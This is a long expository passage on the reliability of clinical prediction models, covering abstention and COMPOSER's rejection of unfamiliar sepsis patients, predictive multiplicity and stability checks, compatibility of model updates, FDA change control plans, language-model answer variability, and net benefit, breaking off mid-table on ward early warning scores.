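Withholding scores from more patients usually lowers the error rate among the rest. To see by how much, designers rank patients from the most to the least confident prediction and plot the error rate against the share of patients who get a score. A steep curve means the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

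In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) report the results of testing a model on 1,000 patients. The model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours.

| Patients without a prediction | Patients with a prediction | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 222 | 22.2% |
| 235 chosen at random | 765 | 170 | 22.2% |
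| The 235 with the lowest confidence | 765 | 140 | 18.3% |

Leaving out almost a quarter of the patients reduced the error rate by only four points, because nearly two thirds of the errors came from confident predictions. For example, the model gave a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function a 78% chance of leaving within 72 hours, but the patient stayed longer. The benefit also depends on how many errors staff correct among the patients left without a prediction. About 156 of the original 222 errors would remain if staff corrected 80% of the errors in that group, and 181 would remain if they corrected half.

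Yu and colleagues hoped to let models that were more explainable act at lower confidence. Their explanation score made almost no difference to which patients were left out, and it didn't match three physicians' ratings of the explanations. The test was poor because the explanations contained factual errors, but it doesn't support the idea that a good explanation can make up for low confidence.

They also tried a stricter method, which accepts a confidence threshold only if a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for predictions above it is within a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the model for long stays could give predictions for only 15% of patients on average, and in about half of the trials no threshold qualified.

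Models that predicted death did much better, covering 86% to 97% of patients with a budget of 10%. But only 9% to 11% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would meet the budget or come close.

### Recognising unfamiliar patients: COMPOSER

To withhold scores from unfamiliar patients, a system has to compare their inputs with the data it learned from. Refusing uncertain predictions doesn't protect patients like the pregnant woman with sickle-cell disease in the first section, whose score of 3% looked very certain. The guarantee that Yu and colleagues tested doesn't help her either, since it covers only patients from the same population as those used to set the threshold.

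COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead, uses a technique called conformal prediction to withhold scores for unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

1. The developers store two sets of examples from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
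2. Every hour, the network condenses a patient's data into a short list of numbers and measures how much it differs from the examples in each set.
3. For each set, it calculates p, the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If p is 0.05 or lower for both sets, the system labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no score.

Suppose each set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 0.03 for that set. The patient still gets a score if p is 0.20 for the other set, because resembling either group is enough.

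COMPOSER refused about 20% of the hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it, so the 0.05 is not the share of patients who go without a score. The rates are probably this high because Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples by how much data was missing and how well the network had predicted the outcome, rather than at random. The test therefore screens out patients with sparse records as well as unusual patients. This can be useful, since a patient who has had few tests may get a low score only because nobody has looked for the problem.

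COMPOSER phases out an old result gradually, whereas eCARTv5 drops it all at once. A result's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the result ages, which moves the reading towards the average. With the network's setting before training, the weight would be about 0.54 after a day. But a high lactate still fades towards normal if nobody repeats the test.

The developers evaluated COMPOSER on records from two US health systems, with 515,720 patients in the whole dataset. AUCs ranged from 0.925 to 0.953. In intensive care at the second health system, which had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one an hour instead of about six. But the share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. That is hard to reconcile with so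 large a fall in false alarms unless alarms were counted differently for the two measures. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old results, so refusing to score unfamiliar patients may not account for the whole improvement.

COMPOSER runs every hour, so a patient who gets an indeterminate result instead of a score at noon may get a score an hour later. In a typical test group, only 1.1% of the patients who developed sepsis had no score at all in the hours before it. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should respond to an indeterminate result, or how that should differ from their response to a low score. They suggest separating out the indeterminate results caused by missing data, which staff could resolve by ordering tests.

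### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments in San Diego that began using COMPOSER. When a patient's risk was high, the system alerted a nurse, who could notify a doctor. The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

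In the later period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for trends and patients' characteristics estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. In addition, 53.4% of patients received all the recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

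More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths depends on the statistical model. Mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. That estimate may be right, but it can't be checked, because both departments started using the alerts and no similar department carried on without them.

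The alerts may also have changed who was counted as having sepsis. Researchers often identify sepsis in records partly from doctors' orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, as Shashikumar and colleagues did. If alerts prompt more of these orders, more mild cases can be counted, which would lower the death rate even if no one was saved. The number of patients with sepsis did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but their typical severity at the start of sepsis was the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation.

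Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomisation can't establish cause, and that they did not look at harm, such as unneeded antibiotics, to patients who got an alert but didn't have sepsis. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues' editorial on the study, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (2024), suggests that patients at the other hospital, a specialist centre, may have been too ill for earlier treatment to help. It adds that staff may have responded well to the alerts because they knew they were being watched, and that it is unknown whether the results would carry over to other hospitals.

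This study could not have measured the value of abstention, however well it was run, because it compared using COMPOSER with not using it. Only a comparison with a version of the same model that scored every patient could show whether abstaining saved any of them.

A later system from the same group adds a second check for patients with uncertain scores. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where few alarms are correct, a language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar patients.

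### Who goes without a score

Refusing to score some patients can improve a model's published results while leaving out the patients who most need attention. In an invented example, a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients will die. Of these patients, 60 die, and the model makes 100 errors. Its designers then have it refuse to score 50 of the patients.

| | Patients | Deaths | Model's errors |
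|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 950 | 45 | 80 |
| Not scored | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |

The error rate falls from 10% to 8.4%, but a quarter of the deaths are among the 5% of patients without a score.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what staff do with a blank. Suppose the old model's 20 errors among the 50 patients were 10 missed deaths and 10 false alarms, so it flagged the other five patients who died. If staff treat a blank as a low score, all 15 deaths go unflagged. Total errors fall from 100 to 95, but missed deaths rise by five. If a doctor instead reviews all 50 patients and recognises 12 of the 15 who are dying, only three are missed. The review would also be a good use of the doctor's time, since 30% of these patients die, compared with under 5% of the others.

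Refusals based on confidence tend to concentrate among high-risk patients when the outcome is rare. One of the models that Yu and colleagues used to predict death gave a prediction only when its confidence was at least about 81%, so it gave none to patients with a predicted risk between 19% and 81%, in a population where about 11% died. Designers can avoid this pattern. COMPOSER withheld scores from patients with sepsis about half as often as from others, because its developers chose the stored examples to reduce missed cases, even if that meant more false alarms.

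These studies give little direct evidence on whether some groups of patients are refused a score more often than others. COMPOSER refused more often in intensive care than in emergency departments: patients without sepsis had no score for 25% to 28% of hours in intensive care, compared with 14% to 16% in emergency departments. These rates don't show how it treats people of different ages or ethnic groups, or people with rare diseases. There is reason to expect differences, because a test for unfamiliarity will tend to withhold scores from people in groups with few examples in the data, and a test for missing data will withhold them from people whom staff examine less.

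An overall refusal rate can easily hide this. If a system gives no score to 24% of a group that makes up one patient in twenty, and to 4% of other patients, its overall refusal rate is only 5%. A hospital can check for this by counting refusals separately for each group. It doesn't need the patients' outcomes to do so, so it can start before the score goes into use.

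## When the same patient gets a different answer: retraining, updates and rewording

A patient can closely resemble the patients in the training data and still get an arbitrary score. COMPOSER's test for unfamiliar patients would not catch this, because it doesn't check whether another equally well-trained model would give the same answer. Vallon and colleagues found this problem, called predictive multiplicity, in their two prostate cancer models. It matters when a hospital chooses a model and whenever someone retrains or replaces it.

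### Why equal accuracy allows disagreement

The AUC depends on how many pairs of patients a model ranks correctly, but not on which pairs. In this invented example, two models predict the risk of death for five patients.

| Patient | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Died | 30% | 8% |
| Q | Died | 8% | 30% |
| R | Survived | 12% | 12% |
| S | Survived | 5% | 5% |
| T | Survived | 3% | 3% |

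Each model correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, so both have an AUC of 0.83. Their calibration is also identical, because the number of deaths among patients given any particular risk is the same for both models. If the alert threshold is 10%, each model catches one death, misses one and raises one false alarm, but model 1 misses Q and model 2 misses P.

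The less accurate two models are, the more they can disagree. If each is correct for 90% of patients, they can disagree on up to 20% of patients, which happens when they never make a mistake on the same patient. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%.

### Refitting the model to see what changes

Developers can measure this instability before a model goes into use. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following check.

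1. Train the model as usual and record its prediction for each patient in the training data.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size from those patients, returning each patient to the pool after drawing them. Some patients will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Train a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original development, including the choice of inputs and settings.
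4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.

The resampling imitates what would have happened if the developers had collected a different set of patients from the same population. For each patient, they then calculate

mean absolute difference = (1/B) × Σ |p_b − p|

Here p is the original prediction, p_b is the prediction from new model number b, and B is the number of new models. Suppose a woman's original risk is 12%, and five new models give her 9%, 14%, 7%, 18% and 11%. The differences are 3, 2, 5, 6 and 1 points, so the mean is 3.4 points. (A real check would use at least 200 models, not five.)

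Riley and Collins also calculate a classification instability index, the share of new models that put a patient on the other side of the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 10%, two of the five models would put this woman below it, so her index is 40%. The average index over all patients is the expected share whose classification would change if the hospital had a different version of the model.

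They tried the check on GUSTO-I, a trial dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven inputs, trained on the full dataset, was very stable, with a mean absolute difference of 0.27 percentage points averaged over all patients. When they trained the same kind of model on only 300 patients, the figure rose to 3 points, and for some patients it was as high as 17. A patient with an original predicted risk of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%.

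The AUC is a poor guide to this instability. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023), a similar model trained on 500 of these patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model trained on the full dataset. When the researchers refitted the 500-patient model, 95% of the AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.82. But the predictions for a patient whose original predicted risk was 20% ranged from about 0 to 80%, compared with 15% to 25% for the full-dataset model.

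A wide range of predictions for the same patient doesn't always change what happens to them. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a model that labels children as high-risk above a threshold of 8%. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, the refitted models mostly gave between 10% and 30%, so nearly all of them would label the child high-risk. If the threshold were 20%, the label could easily change from one refitted model to another.

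The check examines only instability in the population that supplied the data, and Riley and colleagues warn that small, unrepresentative samples may make a model look more stable than it is. A stable model can also be wrong. For example, the pneumonia model's asthma effect came from a real pattern in the records, and it remained after Caruana and colleagues averaged 100 models trained on resampled patients.

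### Disagreement caused by the random seed

Retraining a neural network on the same patients usually produces a different network if the random seed changes. The seed is a number that the developer can set, and it usually determines the network's random starting weights and the order in which the program processes the patients.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) separated this effect from the effect of changing the patients. They retrained each model 100 times, either on new samples of patients or on the same patients with new seeds. The table shows the range of the middle 95% of predictions for simulated patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

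| Model | Adjustable numbers in the model | New patients (500) | Same 500 patients, new seed | New patients (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| Small neural network | 281 | 39 points | 11 points | 13 points |
| Larger neural network | 33,841 | 49 points | 14 points | 15 points |

All three models had nearly the same accuracy, so the networks' extra instability brought no benefit. The logistic regression did not depend on the seed because its training method always reaches the same answer from the same data. However, the comparison favours logistic regression because Miller and Blume generated the simulated outcomes with a logistic formula. A network might be worth its instability if the true relationship were more complicated.

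Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of resampling the patients, but in these figures with 500 patients, it is only a little over a quarter as large. A range of 14 points could still easily change whether a patient gets treatment, for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition.

They also propose a flip rate, the share of pairs of versions that disagree about whether a patient is above the threshold. If 80 of 100 versions put a man above it and 20 put him below, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 32%. On the GUSTO-I data, the networks were again less stable than logistic regression. The ranges were widest for high-risk patients, who were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so much of the instability didn't change any decision.

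### Nineteen ways to predict heart disease

The largest of these comparisons used records from 391 general practices in England. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) predicted the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with 19 techniques. Twelve were families of machine-learning models, such as random forests and neural networks from different software packages. The others were statistical models, including QRISK3, a published British score.

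The data covered 3.66 million people aged 25 to 84 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken a statin. Li and colleagues kept a quarter of the patients for testing and drew 100 samples from the rest. On each sample, they trained the best model they could find from each machine-learning family, which gave 1,200 models in total. Nearly all the techniques used the same inputs as QRISK3, so different inputs can't explain the disagreements.

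All the models had an AUC of about 0.87. But patients to whom QRISK3 gave a risk of about 10% got very different predictions from the others:

| Model | Range of predicted risks |
|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 9.5% to 10.5% |
| Random forest | 2.9% to 9.2% |
| Neural network | 2.4% to 7.2% |
| Logistic regression | 2.2% to 5.8% |

QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Li and colleagues report that 57.8% of them would fall below it under another model. Of the 691,664 patients at or below the threshold, 13.6% would move above it.

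These figures overstate how arbitrary the predictions are, because many of the models had a known defect. Over ten years, many patients die of other causes or move to another practice, so the data don't show whether they would have developed heart disease. QRISK3 allows for this missing follow-up (censoring). The logistic regression and the common machine-learning models counted these patients as healthy, so they underestimated the risk. When Li and colleagues excluded patients with incomplete follow-up, only about 450,000 of the 3.66 million remained.

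The direction of the disagreement also suggests a shared error. For 95% of patients, the neural network's prediction was between 23.2 points below and 0.1 points above QRISK3's. If the models differed only by chance, each would sometimes give the higher prediction.

Some real multiplicity remains after allowing for this. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the predicted risks changed but varied just as much. The same algorithm also gave patients different risks depending on which software package was used to train it. Research teams may choose a package simply because they know its programming language.

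Li and colleagues also explain why the AUC does not show such differences. Ranking a patient at 1.5% above one at 1% counts as much as ranking a patient at 20% above one at 10%. Most people in general practice have a low risk of heart disease, so models can disagree considerably about the few at high risk without much effect on the AUC. The predictions varied most for these high-risk patients.

### What steadier predictions cost

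More data is the most dependable remedy, but the benefit grows slowly. Riley and Collins's full dataset was 136 times the size of their small one and gave an average difference one-eleventh as large. In Miller and Blume's simulation, ten times as many patients made the ranges about a third as wide. Both results roughly fit the usual statistical rule that halving this kind of variation takes four times as many patients. To halve it, a hospital with one year of suitable records would need four years' worth, and the oldest might reflect treatments it no longer uses.

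Meeting a recommended minimum sample size isn't always enough to make a model's predictions stable. For a model with seven inputs, Riley and Collins calculated a minimum of 752 patients. When they trained models on that many, predictions for patients with an original risk of 40% still ranged from about 20% to 60%.

Shrinkage makes a model less responsive to its training data by pulling its weights towards zero. One version, the LASSO, sets some weights to exactly zero and so drops those inputs. Riley and Collins tested it on 752 patients with the seven real inputs and 20 columns of random numbers. The LASSO reduced the average difference from 3.8 points to 2.9. It sometimes kept random columns and dropped real inputs, which limited the improvement. Using the LASSO without the random columns reduced the difference to 1.9 points. Choosing inputs with medical knowledge can therefore improve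 stability about as much as shrinkage does.

Shrinkage weakens real effects as well as accidental ones. If low blood pressure really doubles a patient's odds of death, a heavily shrunken model might estimate an increase of only 50%. The model would be more consistent, but it would systematically underestimate the risk to the sickest patients.

Averaging means training many versions of a model and giving each patient the mean prediction. If only the seed differs, averaging 25 independently trained networks should narrow the range about fivefold, from 14 points to about 3. The hospital then has to run and test 25 networks, and reading all of them is even less practical than reading one. Additive models avoid this problem because the 25 curves for each variable can be averaged into one.

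Averaging can't make up for too few patients. A random forest already averages many trees, but one that Riley and Collins trained on 752 patients with the software's default settings still had an average difference of 4.7 points. Limiting each tree to three levels of splits reduced the difference to 1.9 points. When they set aside 300 of the patients to recalibrate this simpler forest, the difference rose to 4.5 points because fewer patients were left for training. Keeping patients out of training to check or adjust a model can therefore make its predictions less stable.

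Averaging can also hide a disagreement that a doctor would want to know about. In the first section's invented sepsis example, one version put a man's risk at 4% and the other put it at 19%. The average, 11.5%, is above the 10% alert threshold and looks like any other score. A hospital could instead display the range, or withhold the score when the versions disagree about whether to treat.

Riley and colleagues suggest choosing the more stable model when the candidates have similar AUCs and are about equally useful for decisions. This loses nothing if the models really are equally good. If the less stable model is more accurate, the hospital has to weigh the extra patients that model would identify against the number whose treatment would depend on chance. Such patients are most common near the treatment threshold.

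### Replacing a model that staff already know

Developers retrain models because treatments, patients and record-keeping change. An update that is more accurate overall can still make mistakes on patients the old version got right. Staff who have learned from experience when to rely on the old version have no reason to expect these mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how updating a model affects people who use its advice. Workers did 150 rounds of a task, and after 75 rounds the researchers replaced the 80% accurate model with one that was 85% accurate. Worker and model together performed better if the new model kept its mistakes within the old pattern, but worse if it made new kinds of mistakes, despite its higher accuracy. The experiment did not involve clinicians or patients, so it shows that such losses can happen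 but not how large they would be in a hospital.

Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose a hospital tests the old and new versions of a model on 1,000 patients. The old version is right for 800 of them, the new version is right for 850, and both are right for 740.

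| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The score is 740/800, or 0.925. The update corrects 110 errors and introduces 60 new ones, but a report on accuracy alone would show only the net gain of 50. With the same two accuracies, the update could have introduced anywhere from 0 to 150 new errors, giving scores from 1 down to about 0.81.

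To reduce the number of new errors, developers can add a penalty to the training:

average loss + λ × average loss on cases the old model got right

With λ at 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right is penalised twice as heavily as the same mistake on any other case. A higher λ keeps the new model closer to the old one's correct answers but limits how well it can correct the old one's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that developers could trade accuracy for compatibility in this way. Without the penalty, training on more data increased accuracy, but compatibility could still be surprisingly low.

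*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user because an update can suit one person's cases and disrupt another's. The benefit varied widely between users. A hospital's dialysis unit might need a different update from other units, but maintaining several versions would make the same patient more likely to get different answers.

A high compatibility score isn't always desirable, since an exact copy of the old model would score 1 without correcting anything. The score also gives all errors equal weight, so 60 missed cases of sepsis count the same as 60 false alarms. And because it measures correctness by what happened to the patients, a safety repair, such as editing the pneumonia model's asthma term, can appear to introduce new errors.

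### Comparing rankings instead of alerts

The compatibility score requires a threshold, but doctors may use a risk score just to decide whom to see first. Changing the threshold can also change the compatibility score even when the models stay the same. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which both models rank every patient perfectly, but the compatibility score is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new model's threshold.

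Their alternative, a rank-based score, uses the same pairs of patients as the AUC. Of the pairs that the old model ranks correctly, it is the share that the new model also ranks correctly. In one illustration, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly. The new model ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of those 26, so the score is 25/26, or 0.96.

The AUCs limit how low this score can go:

lowest possible score = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

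If the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the lowest possible score is 0.62/0.80, or 0.775. The update could therefore reverse up to 22.5% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly and still raise the AUC.

Ötles and colleagues tested a training penalty based on this score in models that predict death in hospital from intensive-care records. They developed each original model with 1,000 patients and each update with 5,000, then compared the two on another 2,577. They repeated the procedure 40 times with different random splits.

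The average rank-based score was 0.947 for ordinary updates and 0.966 for updates with the penalty, so the share of correctly ranked pairs that the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUC was 0.009 lower with the penalty (95% interval from 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher). The penalty may not have reduced the AUC, but the loss could also be large enough that many hospitals would consider it important.

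These results come from one of 121 combinations of settings. In 57 of them, the penalty significantly improved compatibility without a statistically significant loss of AUC. But the average AUC fell in most combinations, so some loss is likely even where a test of this size couldn't confirm it. Ötles and colleagues did not test the updates with clinicians, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good compatibility score. They suggest using the threshold version for alerts and the rank-based one for scores that help staff prioritise patients.

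As a simpler first check, a hospital can run the old and new versions on last month's patients and list everyone whose two scores fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. This doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Doctors could then review the list before the new version goes live, looking in particular for groups of similar patients whose scores moved in the same direction.

### What US rules allow

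The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 allows a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

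Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain a sepsis score on new records every year and release each update that passes the agreed tests. It could not use the plan to change the score's intended use.

The tests in such a plan determine how well it protects patients from unexpected errors. The update with 60 new errors would pass a test that required only higher accuracy. A manufacturer could add a minimum compatibility score, or a limit on how many patients may cross the treatment threshold, and report both figures to hospitals with each release.

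### Asking a language model twice

A language model's advice can change without any retraining. These models usually produce an answer piece by piece, with each piece chosen at random from several likely ones, so the same question can lead to different answers. Developers can reduce this randomness, but the advice may still change when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words, because the model receives a different input.

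The flip rate can measure this too. Suppose a tester describes a patient's chest pain to a chatbot 20 times in identical words. The chatbot advises going to an emergency department 15 times and booking an ordinary appointment five times. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, 75 disagree, so the flip rate is 39%.

This variation makes it harder to test the effect of wording. If the tester asked the question once in the original words and once with typing mistakes, the two answers could easily differ by chance. It is more informative to ask each version many times and compare how often the chatbot gives each answer. If, over enough repetitions, it recommended emergency care 75% of the time for the original and 55% for the version with mistakes, the wording would be the likely cause.

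Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed patients' messages in ways that should not affect their care. They added typos and extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or more dramatic, and altered or removed references to the patient's gender. They tested four models, including GPT-4 and a model built for medical use. The changes made the models' recommendations less accurate and made the models more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home.

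The direction of that error matters because patients who write hesitantly or make typing mistakes may need care as urgently as anyone else. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models.

A hospital that uses a language model could keep a fixed set of questions, each worded several ways, with answers its doctors have agreed on. Testing each new version on this set before updating would show how often its advice changes with the wording and how many questions it gets wrong that the old version got right. The set would need to include urgent cases described in casual or confused language, since a model that answers neatly written questions consistently may still fail on those.

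## What is lost when the removed pattern was real

Deleting a curve, forcing a direction, capping a dose and shrinking a model's weights all discard patterns, some of which would have held for future patients. A hospital that wants a more predictable score therefore needs to know what it gives up. The AUC is a poor measure of this loss because it is hard to tell how many missed cases a drop of 0.01 represents.

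### Counting the cost in patients

Net benefit expresses the cost in patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, and who needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. The income here is true positives, the flagged patients who do have the outcome. The expenditure is false positives, the patients who get an intervention they didn't need. The treatment threshold t sets the exchange rate:

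net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unneeded intervention. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 patients to compare a model before and after its designers constrain it.

| Model | True positives | False positives | Calculation | Net benefit |
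|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 80 | 270 | 0.080 − 0.270/9 | 0.050 |
| Constrained | 77 | 261 | 0.077 − 0.261/9 | 0.048 |

The constraint lowers net benefit by 0.002, equivalent to losing two true positives per 1,000 patients. The constrained model misses three more cases but spares nine people an unneeded intervention, which at this threshold makes up for one of the missed cases. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, intervening on everyone has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as intervening on nobody. The constrained model therefore keeps 96% of the original model's gain over either strategy.

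Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest net benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter choosing between two bus routes should take the one that has been faster on average. By that standard, a developer can't dismiss a loss of accuracy just because the test was too small to confirm it. But net benefit measured on past patients doesn't count the harm from defects that the test couldn't reveal. Suppose a constraint loses two true positives per 1,000 patients, or 20 per 10,000. If a hidden defect would add 100 misses per 10,000, as in the earlier break-even example, and the constraint would remove it, the constraint is worth using when the probability of the defect is above 20%.

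A model with a lower AUC can also have a higher net benefit, because net benefit depends on calibration as well as ranking. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models. The one with the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't choose between them on AUC alone.

### Small groups with large losses

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 die. Of the 10,000, 25 have a rare heart condition, and 10 of these 25 die. The original model has learned this and gives all 25 a risk of 40%. A reviewer finds the effect implausible and removes it, so the edited model gives these 25 patients the hospital's average risk of 5%.

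At a 10% threshold, the original model flagged all 25 patients and the edited one flags none. The AUC changes little, because the ten deaths are only 2% of all the deaths. If each of these ten patients used to rank above 95% of the survivors and now ranks above 55%, the AUC falls by at most 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.008. Many reviewers would accept a drop of that size in exchange for a more sensible model.

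The loss also looks small in net benefit if the hospital calculates it for all patients. Net benefit falls by 10 true positives minus 15/9, which is about 8 per 10,000 patients, or 0.0008. Among the 25 patients, it falls from 0.33 to zero. A team that removes an effect should therefore calculate the change separately for the patients to whom the effect applied, though with only 25 the result will be very uncertain.

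### When the loss is only apparent

Some of the accuracy a model loses was of no use for the decision. Suppose doctors have always treated patients with a certain condition aggressively, and 4% of them die, but 15% would die without that treatment. A model trained on the hospital's records will learn the 4% risk under usual care, not the 15% risk if untreated.

A family asking what to expect from normal treatment needs the first figure, while a doctor deciding whether to treat the patient needs the second. Editing the model to predict 15% will worsen its calibration on the records, as with the edited asthma term, but will make it a better guide to whom to treat.

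Net benefit can mislead in the same way. With a 10% threshold, the edited model flags 100 of these patients.

| How the hospital counts a true positive | True positives | False positives | Net gain from flagging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died despite treatment | 4 | 96 | −6.7 |
| Would have died without treatment | 15 | 85 | +5.6 |

The first row is based on recorded outcomes, so a patient saved by treatment counts as a false positive. By that measure, the edit amounts to losing nearly seven true positives, but it becomes a gain of more than five when outcomes are judged by what would have happened without treatment.

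However, records from a hospital that treated everyone can't supply the 15%. Anyone who wants to delete an inconvenient pattern can claim that treatment caused it. The measured loss of accuracy will look the same whether or not the claim is true, so the claim needs separate evidence.

### Accurate models that cause harm

A model can even become more accurate because it harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the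 hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on the AUC. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and at first all of them get radiotherapy.

| | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
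| With the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model looks better, because their deaths are what it predicted.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC after a model goes into use is good news. The answer depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom the model selects for treatment.

| Patients the model selects | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
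|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row covers a common kind of alert, which prompts a hospital to treat high-risk patients. If the treatment works, fewer of them have the outcome, so they become harder to tell apart from everyone else and the AUC falls. A hospital that saw only the falling AUC might switch off a model that was saving lives. The researchers think the low AUC in a well-known outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model could reflect either a poor model or useful alerts.

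Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients either. In their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after it goes into use can't have improved anyone's treatment, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

These results cover a deliberately simple case, with one input that takes two values and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so staff can't look up their own situation in the table. In simulations, though, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. When the aim is to decide whom to treat, they recommend prediction under intervention, which means predicting a patient's outcome under each treatment option.

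### Simple and complex scores on hospital wards

Real losses are easiest to see where simple and complex scores are used for the same task, such as warning that a patient on an ordinary ward is deteriorating. NEWS, which eCARTv5 outperformed in the earlier comparison, is added up by hand and ranges from 0 to 20. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* lists its six observations as breathing rate, blood oxygen, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness.

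*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven US hospitals. In 16,693 of them, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care. The table gives results for five of the scores at their high-risk thresholds. It leaves out NEWS2, an update of NEWS that performed much like the original.

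| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (boosted trees) | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 |
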